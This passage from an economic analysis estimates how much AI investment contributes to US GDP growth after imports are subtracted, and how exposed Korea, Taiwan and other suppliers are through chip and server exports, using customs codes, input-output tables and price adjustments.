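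Estimates disagree most about the last quarter of 2025, because they treat imports differently. In a Fed analysis, Soto and colleagues put AI investment's contribution to growth at 0.75 percentage points, or 0.14 after subtracting 0.61 for imports. The bank TD Securities, quoted in FXStreet's *US GDP*, starts from a similar 0.7 points but subtracts 1.3 for imports, concluding that AI reduced growth by about 0.6 points. TD counts imported semiconductors as well as computers, which includes chips that American factories build into servers but also chips that end up in cars and washing machines. The Fed analysis therefore probably subtracts too little, and TD too much.

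TD finds that AI investment contributed roughly zero to GDP growth in 2025 as a whole. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, calls the contribution "basically zero" in Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*. In the same article, economic analyst Joseph Politano attributes 0.2 percentage points of the year's 2.2 per cent growth, or 9 per cent of it, to AI. Carson Group estimates a contribution of 0.8 points for the year.

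At the other extreme, the 92 per cent figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who used it for the share of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 that came from investment in information processing equipment and software, without subtracting imports. Wells repeats it as AI's share of GDP growth and adds that AI investment now contributes more than consumer spending. But after subtracting imports, the Bank of Italy's figures show that consumer spending contributed more in both quarters, at 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.6 for technology investment.

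Timing explains much of the remaining difference. Carpinelli and colleagues cover nine months that began with a rush of imports, when purchases of foreign computers rose at an annual rate of 236 per cent. Their "around 20 per cent" is a little high, since their rounded quarterly figures sum to 1.1 points out of 7.5, or 15 per cent. Knightley compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out such rushes. But Knightley's figures predate the annual revision of 30 September 2026, and BEA has since raised second-quarter growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent.

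The growth formula uses import volumes, so import bills also have to be adjusted for price changes. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a 13.1 per cent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. If a country's import bill rises by 30 per cent while prices rise by 13 per cent, the volume of imports has grown by only 15 per cent. Knightley adjusts imports with a producer price index for electronic components, a reasonable substitute for a price index of AI servers.

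Carpinelli and colleagues also add up the value that technology industries produce, instead of the equipment that companies buy. Imports don't need to be subtracted, because value added already excludes them. This method gives 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40 per cent of growth in that half-year. The figure is higher partly because it includes sales of computing and AI services, much of which would continue during a halt to training. It also includes technology work unrelated to AI.

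### The third quarter of 2026

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the latest quarter, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI made almost no net contribution to this growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips, so the two roughly cancelled out. This comparison excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which would make the net contribution somewhat larger.

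Analysts at the Russian firm Эйлер (Euler) calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth, according to the business newspaper Kommersant (2026). If AI investment added about as much, it accounted for roughly 35 per cent of growth before imports are subtracted and close to nothing after. The imported servers are also counted in investment or inventories, so without them both the addition and the subtraction would disappear. Kommersant therefore misreads the accounts when it concludes that AI spending is holding the American economy back.

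Inventories create a timing problem for the method. Suppose a distributor imports servers in September and a cloud company installs them in November. GDP is unaffected in September because the import and the addition to inventories cancel. But the AI calculation leaves out inventories, so it shows a drag in the third quarter and an unexplained boost in the fourth. Something like this may have happened in 2026. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in investment mainly to inventories and equipment, and Kommersant reports that companies bought early to avoid a tariff, due on 4 December, on polysilicon products.

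Adding up four quarters reduces the problem. Econbrowser's earlier post *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) found that investment and imports had also roughly cancelled each other out in every quarter it covered except the second quarter of 2026. Knightley's net share of about a third is for the year ending in that quarter, so it may fall when the third quarter is included.

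The upward revision to investment came mainly from software, largely because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). AI's measured contribution can therefore rise even if companies bought no more software than statisticians first thought. The latest figures could still change when BEA publishes its third estimate on 23 December.

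### When growth is close to zero

Dividing by total growth works badly when growth is small, and the last quarter of 2025 is the clearest case. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put growth in that quarter at 1.4 per cent. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives the current figure, 0.2 per cent. The table divides the contributions the Fed economists estimated for that quarter by each figure, deliberately mixing data vintages to isolate the effect of the GDP revision.

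| 2025 Q4 | Contribution | Share if growth was 1.4% | Share if growth was 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before subtracting imports | 0.75 points | 54% | 375% |
| After subtracting imports | 0.14 points | 10% | 70% |

Technology's share of GDP growth is even less reliable for the first quarter of 2025, because it depends heavily on which estimate of growth is used. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology's net contribution was almost 0.3 percentage points. GDP was then thought to have shrunk by 0.6 per cent, which gave a share of about minus 50 per cent. BEA has since revised growth to plus 0.1 per cent, which changes the share to about 300 per cent.

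A share above 100 per cent only means that other parts of the economy shrank or that imports rose. Even in ordinary quarters, the positive contributions add up to more than total growth because some components are negative. A sensible rule is to report contributions only in percentage points when annualised growth is below about 1 per cent, and to calculate shares over at least four quarters.

### Separating AI from ordinary technology spending

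National accounts have no separate line for AI, so analysts must count either all spending on the relevant lines or only the part above an earlier trend. Soto and colleagues describe the second approach, which extends the pre-2023 trend and treats any spending above it as AI spending.

The choice of baseline matters a lot for software. Carson Group reports that real software investment grew by 14 per cent in 2025, against an average of 9 per cent a year from 2010 to 2024. Assuming for illustration that software makes up 2.5 per cent of GDP, it contributed 0.35 percentage points to growth. At its earlier average rate it would have contributed about 0.23 points, so only 0.12 points are above trend. The choice matters much less for computers, because spending on them rose by 72 per cent and almost any trend would account for only a small part of that.

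The above-trend figure is usually the better starting point for measuring exposure, since companies would presumably have kept buying ordinary software without the AI boom. It becomes less reliable over time because, as Soto and colleagues warn, other changes gradually affect the comparison. A trend from before 2023 is weak evidence of what companies would be buying in 2028 without the boom.

The accounts may also miss some AI activity. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that statisticians may count AI servers as parts used up in production rather than as investment. Recorded service exports may also omit some of the income that American designers earn on chips made abroad. Both errors would understate AI's contribution to US growth.

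### Displacement of other investment

The growth calculation treats AI investment as additional to all other activity. If data centres take electricians, credit and chips away from other projects, part of that investment only replaces other activity, and part of the lost activity would return after a pause.

Investment outside AI has been weak. Knightley finds that US business investment outside technology and housing fell year over year for six consecutive quarters through the first quarter of 2026. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm quoted by Fortune (2025), wrote in December 2025 that private fixed investment was rising only because of AI. Company accounts show a similar pattern. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), growth in capital and R&D spending among listed companies came entirely from the largest ones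 that were positive about AI.

These figures show that AI investment rose while other investment fell, but not that the first caused the second. Knightley says AI has "effectively cannibalised" other investment, but attributes a fall in technology construction outside data centres to the end of a government subsidy programme for chip factories. Rainey writes that data centres also squeezed out home building, which fell at a 3.3 per cent rate in the third quarter of 2026, while Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right if borrowing for AI pushed up interest rates. The National Memo reports, sceptically, a common view that AI explains most of the past year's one-percentage-point rise in the ten-year US government bond yield.

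The evidence for competition over physical resources is stronger. The National Memo cites widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers. Wells reports that consumer memory prices rose more than 170 per cent in a year as AI companies outbid other buyers, and that Micron decided to stop selling memory to consumers.

But the timing does not fit simple displacement. The run of declines that Knightley described ended in the second quarter of 2026, while AI spending was still rising. In October, Kathy Bostjancic of the insurer Nationwide saw "strengthening capex outside of tech", according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. Some displacement is very likely, but nobody has measured it well enough to support a precise correction.

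An analyst can still test how much displacement would matter by assuming that each dollar of domestic output from AI investment displaces 30 cents of other output. The Fed economists' estimate for early 2026 would then fall from 0.73 points to 0.51. In the loss formula, R, the share of affected activity that a country does not redirect, would fall to at most 70 per cent once workers and lenders had returned to other projects.

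TD's estimates do not make this correction. The bank calculates that US fixed investment would have fallen by 1.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 without the AI boom, instead of rising by 2.6 per cent. This describes where the growth came from, but it is a poor estimate of what would have happened without AI investment, because interest rates, wages and memory prices would all have been lower.

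### Percentage points, shares and levels

AI investment's contribution to GDP growth depends on how much that investment rises in a year, but a pause could remove all of it. In a hypothetical example, one country invests a steady 3 per cent of GDP in AI each year, half of it produced at home. Because this investment grows only as fast as the economy, it accounts for about 3 per cent of growth before imports are subtracted. A second country raises its AI investment from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent of GDP in a single year, all of it produced at home, which adds half a percentage point to growth. If AI investment stopped, the first country would lose 1.5 per cent of GDP and the second would lose 0.7 per cent, even though AI investment contributed much less to the first country's growth.

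AI investment as a share of GDP, after subtracting imports, is the better input for the loss formula. It also avoids dividing by a growth rate that may be close to zero. AI investment's contribution to growth in percentage points is best for following one country from quarter to quarter, or for estimating how much growth would slow if AI investment stopped rising. Its share of growth is a good headline figure, but it depends as much on the rest of the economy as on AI.

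The level of AI investment in the United States is uncertain in much the same way as the growth figures. Carson Group puts AI-related investment at 4.1 per cent of GDP in 2024 and 4.5 per cent in 2025, but this includes IT equipment and software that companies would have bought anyway. Mint reports a narrower measure, the increase since early 2020, at about 1.2 per cent of GDP, compared with 1.5 per cent at the same stage of the 1990s internet boom. AI's true share before subtracting imports probably lies between 1.2 and 4.5 per cent.

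Subtracting imports lowers AI investment's share of GDP growth by an amount that varies greatly with the type of spending. Carpinelli and colleagues find that imports of computers and parts are worth more than half of all US investment in information processing equipment. A dollar of data-centre construction or in-house software contains far more American output than a dollar of servers.

### China, Ireland and Malaysia

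The method works best in the United States because BEA publishes such detailed data. Other countries with large data-centre sectors publish less, so analysts must fill the gaps with assumptions. The investment and growth figures in the examples below are invented.

China's statistics office publishes how much consumption, investment and net exports each contribute to quarterly growth, but gives no separate figures for computers or software. Its monthly fixed-asset investment figures break spending down by industry, but they are in current prices and include land purchases, which are not part of GDP. An analyst could instead start from the capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and the other cloud companies, remove land and foreign sites, and adjust for prices. If that spending rose by 0.3 per cent of GDP in a year and a third of the increase went on imports, the net contribution would be 0.2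 percentage points. With GDP growing at 5 per cent, AI's share of growth would be 4 per cent. The import fraction is the weakest assumption, because it depends on how many Chinese data centres use domestic chips.

The main difficulty in Ireland is that GDP includes enormous profits that foreign multinationals book there. The Irish statistics office therefore also publishes modified gross national income, which removes much of this distortion. In 2024 it was about €320 billion, against GDP of roughly €560 billion. Suppose data-centre spending rises by €2 billion in a year and a third of that stays in Ireland after the racks are bought, as in the Bank of Italy example. The contribution is 0.12 percentage points measured against GDP and 0.21 against modified income. The share of growth is even less stable. Irish GDP jumped in early 2025 when drug companies rushed exports to the United States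 ahead of tariffs, so data centres' share of growth in that period would have looked tiny.

Malaysia's quarterly accounts divide fixed investment into structures, machinery and equipment, and other assets, so servers are counted with factory machines. Customs records can help separate them. In an economy of $450 billion, roughly Malaysia's size, a rise in data-centre investment from $4 billion to $9 billion would add 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. If two-thirds of the increase were spent on foreign equipment, the contribution after imports would be 0.37 points. With GDP growing at 5 per cent, subtracting imports would reduce data-centre investment's share of growth from 22 to 7 per cent.

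Malaysia also exports large amounts of electronics, which would badly distort the American import adjustment. Soto and colleagues subtract net imports, meaning imports minus exports. If Malaysian chip exports rose by $5 billion in the same year, net imports would fall even as data centres bought more foreign servers. The estimated contribution of AI investment would then rise to about 1.5 points, although the extra income came from chip factories. In a country that exports electronics, the analyst should subtract only the imports that go into data centres and measure exports separately.

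## Chip and server exports

Countries that supply AI hardware depend on exports, and the simplest indicator of that dependence is semiconductors' share of goods exports. In South Korea the share averaged 20 per cent over the past five years, according to Ekonomist's *Güney Kore’den tarihi rekor* (2026). *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), a study by AMRO, a regional body that monitors East Asian economies, gives 24.4 per cent for 2025. By November 2026 the share had reached 51.8 per cent.

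The same indicator is only 32 per cent for Taiwan in the latest official data, much lower than for Korea, but it understates Taiwan's dependence on AI. Taiwan also builds servers, which customs officers classify as computers even though chips account for most of their value.

| | South Korea, November 2026 | Taiwan, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All goods exports | $121.6 billion | $96.8 billion |
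| Chips | $63.0 billion (51.8%) | $31.2 billion (32.2%) |
| Computers (Korea); information, communication and audio-video goods (Taiwan) | $7.1 billion (5.9%) | $47.6 billion (49.2%) |
| Both | 57.6% | 81.4% |

The Korean figures come from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. The Taiwanese totals come from EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026), and Taiwan's chip figure comes from 何's *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (2026). The ranking reverses when servers are included.

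Even the corrected shares overstate what either country would lose. They include phone chips and routers, and they count foreign parts as if the exporter had made them. A better indicator corrects for each of these problems:

Export exposure = X × a × (1 − r) × v ÷ Y

- X is the value of exports in the chosen customs categories.
- a is the part of those exports that exists because of AI demand.
- r is the part that the country only re-exports.
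- v is domestic value added, the income the country keeps from each dollar of its own exports.
- Y is GDP.

The result is the export part of A in the loss formula, where A is AI-dependent activity as a share of GDP. It covers all AI demand, so the analyst must multiply it by F to find the part a particular pause would affect.

### Customs codes

Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of numbered categories. They share the first six digits of each code and can add more digits of their own. Five entries cover most AI hardware:

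| HS code | Goods | Exporters it matters for |
|---|---|---|
| 8542 | Chips, including processors (8542.31) and memory (8542.32) | South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore |
| 8471.50 | Processing units, including complete AI servers | Taiwan, Mexico, Vietnam |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units, including server baseboards | Taiwan, Mexico, Vietnam |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts, including graphics cards | Taiwan, Mexico, Vietnam |
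| 8486 | Machines for making chips | Netherlands, Japan, United States |

*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, counts only goods under the three computer codes as AI trade. It excludes laptops, which have a separate code, and processors, because code 8542.31 mixes AI chips with many others.

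World trade in the three categories exceeded $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65 per cent more than a year earlier. It made up roughly 2 per cent of all goods trade, up from 1 per cent in 2018. The World Trade Organization's estimate of the share is about 15 per cent, more than seven times as high, because it counts about 100 product lines, from raw silicon to chipmaking machines.

More detailed trade codes don't always make chip imports easier to measure. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, but imports recorded under it are far lower than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would imply. De Soyres and colleagues suspect that most of these chips enter the country inside graphics cards and server assemblies.

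Countries also classify the same shipment differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan both recorded about $13 billion of trade with each other in the three computer categories combined. US officials put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwanese officials recorded larger amounts under each of the other two codes. The figure for 8471.50 alone is therefore much smaller in Taiwanese data than in American data, so it is safer to add the three codes together.

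Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, took a broader approach, using a language model to select the ten-digit US trade codes that cover goods used to build or run AI infrastructure. The list covers 23 per cent of US imports. Imports of these goods grew by 73 per cent from 2023 to 2025, while all other imports grew by 3 per cent. The list suits a study of how much the United States buys, but many of the goods on it also go to customers other than AI companies.

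The Fed economists' three codes are too narrow for comparing exporters because they exclude chips. Korea, which sells memory mainly as chips, would look almost unexposed. Adding codes 8542 and 8486 fixes this but brings in many goods unrelated to AI, which the analyst has to remove in the next step. The analyst should use the same list of codes for every country, even if some entries are close to zero.

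### The part that AI demand explains

No customs code separates AI chips from other chips. Korea's monthly trade figures do not even show high-bandwidth memory separately, as Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) points out.

Korean chip sales to Taiwan should rise with AI demand, because Taiwan's TSMC joins Korean high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia's processors. The Bank of Korea found that Taiwan's share of Korean chip exports grew from 9.0 per cent in 2022 to 19.9 per cent in 2025, according to Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026). The 10.9-point increase was worth about $19 billion in 2025. This figure probably underestimates AI demand, because Korea also ships server memory to China, Vietnam and the United States.

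Another method compares chip exports with their level before the boom, taken as 20 per cent of all exports, or a quarter of the value of all other exports. If Korean chips had kept to that ratio, their 2025 export value would have been about 23 per cent lower. The difference rises to about 65 per cent for the first three quarters of 2026, when chips made up 42 per cent of exports, and to 77 per cent for November. But this method attributes every change since the earlier period to AI, including the ordinary ups and downs of the memory market.

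Applied to Taiwan, it gives about 75 per cent. The Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank, reports that AI-related hardware makes up around 80 per cent of Taiwan's exports, up from half before the pandemic. That category must be loose, because all technology products together make up roughly 80 per cent of Taiwan's exports. The institute also reports that Taiwan's exports other than chips and AI servers have fallen by 40 per cent since 2022, partly because of Chinese competition. Technology's share would therefore have risen somewhat even without an AI boom, so 75 per cent is likely too high.

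Counting only the chips that go into AI servers would instead understate Korea's exposure. 박 (2026) reports in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* that manufacturers have moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory, leaving less for ordinary memory and raising its price. Korean exporters now earn more even on memory chips for cheap laptops because of AI. They would lose that extra income too if AI demand fell, so the comparison with the period before the boom is the better basis for Korea.

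### Re-exports and assembly

Taiwan's finance ministry expects the island to rank seventh or eighth among the world's exporters in 2026. Hong Kong and the Netherlands rank ahead of it, according to 世界新聞網's *台灣10月出口967億美元 創單月新高*, but much of what they export is re-exported goods from other countries.

Hong Kong is the extreme case, because re-exports make up nearly all of its exports and r is therefore close to 1. Over the twelve months to November 2025, it exported HK$5.13 trillion of goods and imported HK$5.55 trillion, according to the Hong Kong government's *2025年11月份商品貿易貨值* (2025). Its exports were more than one and a half times its GDP of roughly HK$3.3 trillion. When a Hong Kong trader buys Korean memory for $100 million and sells it in Shenzhen for $105 million, Hong Kong's exports rise by $105 million but its income rises by at most $5 million. An analyst who skipped this step would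 probably rank Hong Kong among the economies most exposed to AI.

Traders' margins are also income, so an analyst can add them back as a separate item. For Hong Kong, they might make up most of the total.

Malaysia and Singapore raise a different problem because their factories do work on the chips they export. Assembly and testing plants import finished silicon wafers, cut them into chips, then package, test and export the chips. After this work, customs officers do not treat the chips as re-exports, although most of their value still comes from abroad. Electrical and electronic goods made up about 40 per cent of Malaysia's exports in 2024, similar to Taiwan's or Korea's share before the boom.

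If a Malaysian plant receives silicon worth $90, packages and tests it, and exports the chips for $100, Malaysia keeps at most $10. If a Korean factory keeps $70 of every $100, then $10 billion of chip exports would bring Korea $7 billion and Malaysia at most $1 billion. The Malaysian plant may never own the chips, in which case balance-of-payments statistics record only its fee, while customs data record the full $100.

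Singapore makes and tests chips, and it re-exports large quantities of other countries' electronics. Its statistics office separates re-exports from domestic exports, which makes r easy to find. Estimating v is harder because no single ratio suits both a memory factory and a testing plant. Oxford Economics' *Asia Chip Export Index May 2026* (2026) combines Singapore with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and mainland China, which is useful for following the chip cycle but obscures these differences.

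Company accounts can also be misleading. About 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year was invoiced to Singapore, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 per cent. Analysts should therefore use shipping destinations rather than billing locations.

### Equipment makers

A chip-only share leaves out the most valuable part of the Dutch role in AI, ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and fall under customs heading 8486. ASML's sales in 2024 were €28.3 billion, or about 2.5 per cent of Dutch GDP. That percentage overstates what the Netherlands would lose, because ASML buys its optics from Zeiss in Germany and makes some of its light sources in California. However, Dutch suppliers earn part of the money.

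Japan's monthly export headlines rarely separate chipmaking equipment from chips. Total exports rose 20.5 per cent on the year to a record 11.8 trillion yen in October 2026. In The Business Times' *Japan’s exports set record in October on strong chip-related demand* (2026), analysts attributed this to chips and chipmaking machines. They also said companies had passed on higher costs, which raises export values without adding much income. Japan's economy shrank in the third quarter despite strong exports.

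When a country publishes too little detail about its exports, analysts can estimate them from its customers' import records. According to Bank of Korea figures reported in Financial News, the Netherlands supplied 26.0 per cent of Korea's chipmaking-equipment imports, Japan 23.7 per cent and the United States 16.9 per cent. Adding the equivalent purchases by Taiwan, China and the other chipmaking countries gives an estimate of Dutch and Japanese equipment exports that does not depend on Dutch or Japanese statistics.

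Equipment makers sell mainly to factories that are expanding. In a hypothetical example, chipmakers expand their capacity by 15 per cent a year and replace 5 per cent of it. If they stop expanding, equipment orders fall by three-quarters even though chip production stays the same. The Dutch and Japanese figures may therefore fall faster than Taiwan's in a long pause, even if they are smaller. In a short pause, chipmakers might keep building plants they had already started.

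Taiwan's imports of chipmaking equipment rose by 83.4 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *傳產10月出口平均增幅為25.7％ 復甦基礎…更穩了*.

### From American spending to income in supplier countries

Export figures count a component again each time it crosses a border. Korean memory may go to Taiwan, then to Mexico inside a server part, then to Texas in a finished rack, and Korea, Taiwan and Mexico will each record it as an export. Economists trace these supply chains with input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other industry. International versions also show which country each purchase comes from.

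In a simple example, an American cloud company buys a $100 server from a Taiwanese assembler. The assembler keeps $10 as wages and profit, and pays $50 to a Taiwanese chipmaker and $40 to a Korean memory company. The chipmaker spends $10 on Japanese materials, and the memory company spends $8 on them.

| | Exports | Income kept |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $100 | $50 |
| South Korea | $40 | $32 |
| Japan | $18 | $18 |
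| Total | $158 | $100 |

Customs records show $158 of exports for a $100 purchase, although the incomes earned from it add up to exactly $100. The example leaves out Nvidia, whose profit on the processors is usually included in the server's customs value. Much of what Taiwan appears to earn from an AI server therefore goes to Nvidia, an American company.

With real tables, economists follow every round of purchases at once:

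Income = V × (I − A)⁻¹ × f

- f is the final purchase, such as $100 billion of American spending on data centres, divided by industry and country.
- A is a grid showing how much each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output. It is not the A of the loss formula.
- I is the identity matrix, the grid equivalent of the number 1.
- V holds the share of each industry's output that becomes wages, profits and taxes.

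The inverse (I − A)⁻¹ adds up the original order, the suppliers' orders, their suppliers' orders and so on. An analyst can put the extra data-centre spending into f and calculate the income it creates in each country. American spending matters most to Asian suppliers. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) estimate that about 90 per cent of the equipment for the US AI boom comes from East Asia.

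International input-output tables appear slowly because statisticians have to reconcile the accounts of dozens of countries. The OECD's 2025 edition ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also groups chips, servers, phones and measuring instruments as one industry, so a packaging plant and an advanced chip factory in the same country are assigned the same ratio.

Standard tables also treat a chipmaking machine as an investment rather than an input to the chips it makes, so tracing a server order back through the supply chain never reaches ASML's machine sales. The analyst has to add chipmakers' investment to f or estimate Dutch and Japanese exposure separately.

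De Soyres and colleagues report gross customs values without making this conversion. They found that Taiwan's exports to the United States in the three computer categories reached roughly 14 per cent of Taiwanese GDP in the second quarter of 2025. If Taiwan kept between 25 and 40 cents of each dollar, the income would be 3.5 to 5.6 per cent of GDP. The quarter may also have been unusual, because Taiwan's shipments to other countries fell at the same time and some of them may have moved to the American market.

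The Fed economists traced the rise in demand to the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, while European imports of AI hardware grew only slightly. Mexico sold nearly all its AI hardware to the United States, and a significant share of the imported inputs for that hardware came from Taiwan. Vietnam sold to a wider range of customers. A pause that bound only American companies would therefore affect a larger share of Mexico's AI hardware exports than of Vietnam's.

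Recent trade totals give a rough check on v without any tables. Taiwan's exports in October 2026 were about $36 billion higher than a year earlier, and its imports were about $30 billion higher. About $9 billion of the extra imports were capital equipment, which will last for years. The other $21 billion equals 58 cents for each extra dollar of exports, though it includes more expensive oil and goods for Taiwanese consumers. In Korea, imports rose by only 36 cents for each extra dollar of exports in the year to November, even with equipment and oil included. Korea kept more of each extra dollar partly because it makes more of its exports at home, but mainly because its export prices were much higher.

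### Prices and volumes

Korean chip exports in October 2026 were worth $56.5 billion, 259.4 per cent more than a year earlier, as 박 (2026), in *반도체 수출 259% 폭증…10월 ICT 수출 703억 달러 '역대 최대'*, reports. The Bank of Korea's index of chip export prices rose by 159.8 per cent over the same period, according to Head Topics' *한국은행, 10월 수입물가 1.8% 하락·수출물가 반등 발표*. Dividing the rise in value by the rise in price shows the change in volume:

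3.594 ÷ 2.598 = 1.38

Korea's chip exports therefore grew by about 38 per cent after adjusting for price changes. At the previous year's prices, they would have been worth about $22 billion.

The simple indicator, chips' share of exports, rose in Korea from about 26 per cent in October 2025 to 49 per cent a year later, almost entirely because of prices. Removing price changes from both chips and total exports reduces the later figure to about 27 per cent. That estimate could be a point or two off because it combines figures from two agencies that cover slightly different goods.

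Korea's exports in the broader category of computers, electronics and optical goods also grew much more in value than in volume, by 214.8 per cent compared with 51.2 per cent, according to 박 (2026), in *10월 수출물량 43.9% 급증…반도체 호조에 증가율 역대 최고*. Chip exports from the five Asian economies in the Oxford Economics index rose by 80.7 per cent in value and 28.3 per cent in volume in the year to March 2026, the widest gap on record.

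The average value per chip can rise without a price increase if manufacturers switch to better chips, as SK Hynix does when it replaces one generation of high-bandwidth memory with another. 세계일보's *‘반도체의 힘’… 11월 수출액 1216억弗 역대 최대* (2026) reports that Korea's trade ministry attributed November's record both to high prices and to larger supplies of high-bandwidth memory from expanded plants. Price indices are meant to track the same product over time, whereas dividing export value by the number of chips counts better quality as a price increase.

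Memory prices swing because new factories take years to build, so supply can hardly change in the short run. When demand grows, customers bid against each other for the same chips. When new factories open or demand weakens, prices can collapse. Past downturns have cut memory prices by 40 to 60 per cent, according to AMRO. In October 2026 the contract price of one standard type of working memory was almost four times its level a year earlier, and a standard storage chip cost seven times as much as a year earlier. The storage chip's price then fell by 8 per cent in November.

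If memory still makes up about two-thirds of Korea's chip exports, as AMRO found, halving its price would cut the value of November's chip exports by $21 billion. Chips' share of all exports would fall from 52 to 42 per cent, even though Korea would have shipped the same number of chips. A pause would reduce volumes as well. If customers bought 20 per cent less memory at half the price, memory revenue would fall by 60 per cent.

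The income that Korea keeps would fall even faster than revenue. A chip that sells for $10 and contains $3 of imported inputs has a v of 70 per cent. If the price rises by 160 per cent to $26 and the inputs cost the same, Korea keeps $23 and v rises to 88 per cent. Applying the old ratio would give an estimate of only $18. Years-old input-output tables therefore understate exposure in a boom, and tables drawn up at the peak would overstate it afterwards.

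Higher memory prices raise the value of Taiwan's server exports, but much of the increase goes to South Korea, because Taiwanese assemblers buy memory there and pass on the cost. 聯合新聞網's *10月出口創紀錄寫5大亮點 連36紅為史上最長成長週期* reports that South Korea became Taiwan's largest source of imports for the first time in October 2026, with 18.9 per cent of the total, after memory prices soared.

An estimate of exposure to a pause next year should include income from unusually high prices, because Korea would lose that income. Park Sang-hyun of the brokerage iM Securities considers a serious fall in chip exports unlikely unless AI investment slows sharply or the technology conflict between the United States and China gets much worse (The Straits Times, *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom*, 2026). The case for including this income is weaker over five years, since new factories would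 probably bring prices down even if scaling continued. An analyst can show both possibilities by calculating the indicator once at current prices and once at average prices over a full memory cycle.

Real GDP growth excludes most of this income because statisticians remove price changes from it. Korea's exports doubled in the year to November 2026, but the Bank of Korea expects the economy to grow by only 3.9 per cent this year. The gain appears instead in the purchasing power of exports, as each unit of Korean exports in October could buy 21.3 per cent more imports than a year before.

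### Korea and Taiwan as shares of GDP

The last step changes the denominator from total exports to GDP. A share of exports depends on how well a country's other exporters are doing, and it doesn't reflect how much the country exports overall. If Korean car exports collapsed, chips' share of exports would rise even though Korea earned no more from AI.

The table below applies the method to 2026. The export values scale the months published so far up to a full year. They cover only chips for Korea, but all electronics and communication goods for Taiwan. GDP is a rounded guess of $2.1 trillion for Korea and $1.0 trillion for Taiwan. The AI shares come from the comparison with the period before the boom. The table ignores re-exports because both countries make or assemble most of these goods themselves.

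| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| X: exports | $500 billion | $720 billion |
| Exports as a share of GDP | 24% | 72% |
| a: part due to AI demand | 65% | 75% |
| v: income kept per dollar | 80% | 41% |
| AI export income | $260 billion | $221 billion |
| Export exposure | 12% of GDP | 22% of GDP |

The values of v are assumptions. For Taiwan, 41 per cent is an average of 65 per cent for chips and other electronic parts and 25 per cent for servers and similar goods, weighted by October's exports. For Korea, figures for 2025 offer some guidance. Chip exports of $173.4 billion were equal to about 9.3 per cent of GDP, while AMRO estimates that the whole chip sector, including materials, equipment, logistics and construction, accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of GDP. If that estimate covers all domestic suppliers, Korea kept at most 75 to 86 cents of each dollar of chip exports.

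Measured by gross exports, Taiwan looks three times as exposed as Korea. After the corrections, it is less than twice as exposed, and Korea earns slightly more in dollars. If the assumption for servers is changed to 15 or 35 per cent, Taiwan's exposure ranges from 19 to 25 per cent of GDP, which is still higher than Korea's.

Korea's result is less stable because it depends on memory prices. If Korea's chips sold for half as much, annual exports would fall from $500 billion to $250 billion, while imported inputs would still cost about $100 billion. The income left in Korea from all chip exports, including those not due to AI demand, would fall from $400 billion to $150 billion.

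Published shares of GDP are often much higher than these estimates. Financial News' *AI Semiconductors Break Through the Roof* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that Korea's AI-related exports will reach 30 per cent of GDP in 2026, up from below 10 per cent over the previous decade. That is plausible for gross exports, since chips alone come to 24 per cent and Korea also sells storage drives and other hardware. But GDP counts only value added, so dividing gross exports by GDP does not show what share of the economy depends on AI. The gross ratio can be far higher than the value-added share, as Taiwan's 72 per cent shows.

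## Stock-market concentration

Growth and export data measure past activity, while stock-market concentration is calculated from share prices, which depend on the profits investors expect for years ahead. On its own, though, concentration is a poor guide to what a country's residents would lose.

### Two measures

The simpler measure is the combined weight, which adds up the market shares of the AI-dependent companies. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) instead squares the share of every company in the market and adds up the squares:

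HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When market shares are expressed in per cent, the HHI ranges from almost 0, for a market of very many tiny companies, to 10,000, for a market with only one. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

| Company | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 40% | 10% |
| Server maker | 10% | 10% |
| Bank | 20% | 40% |
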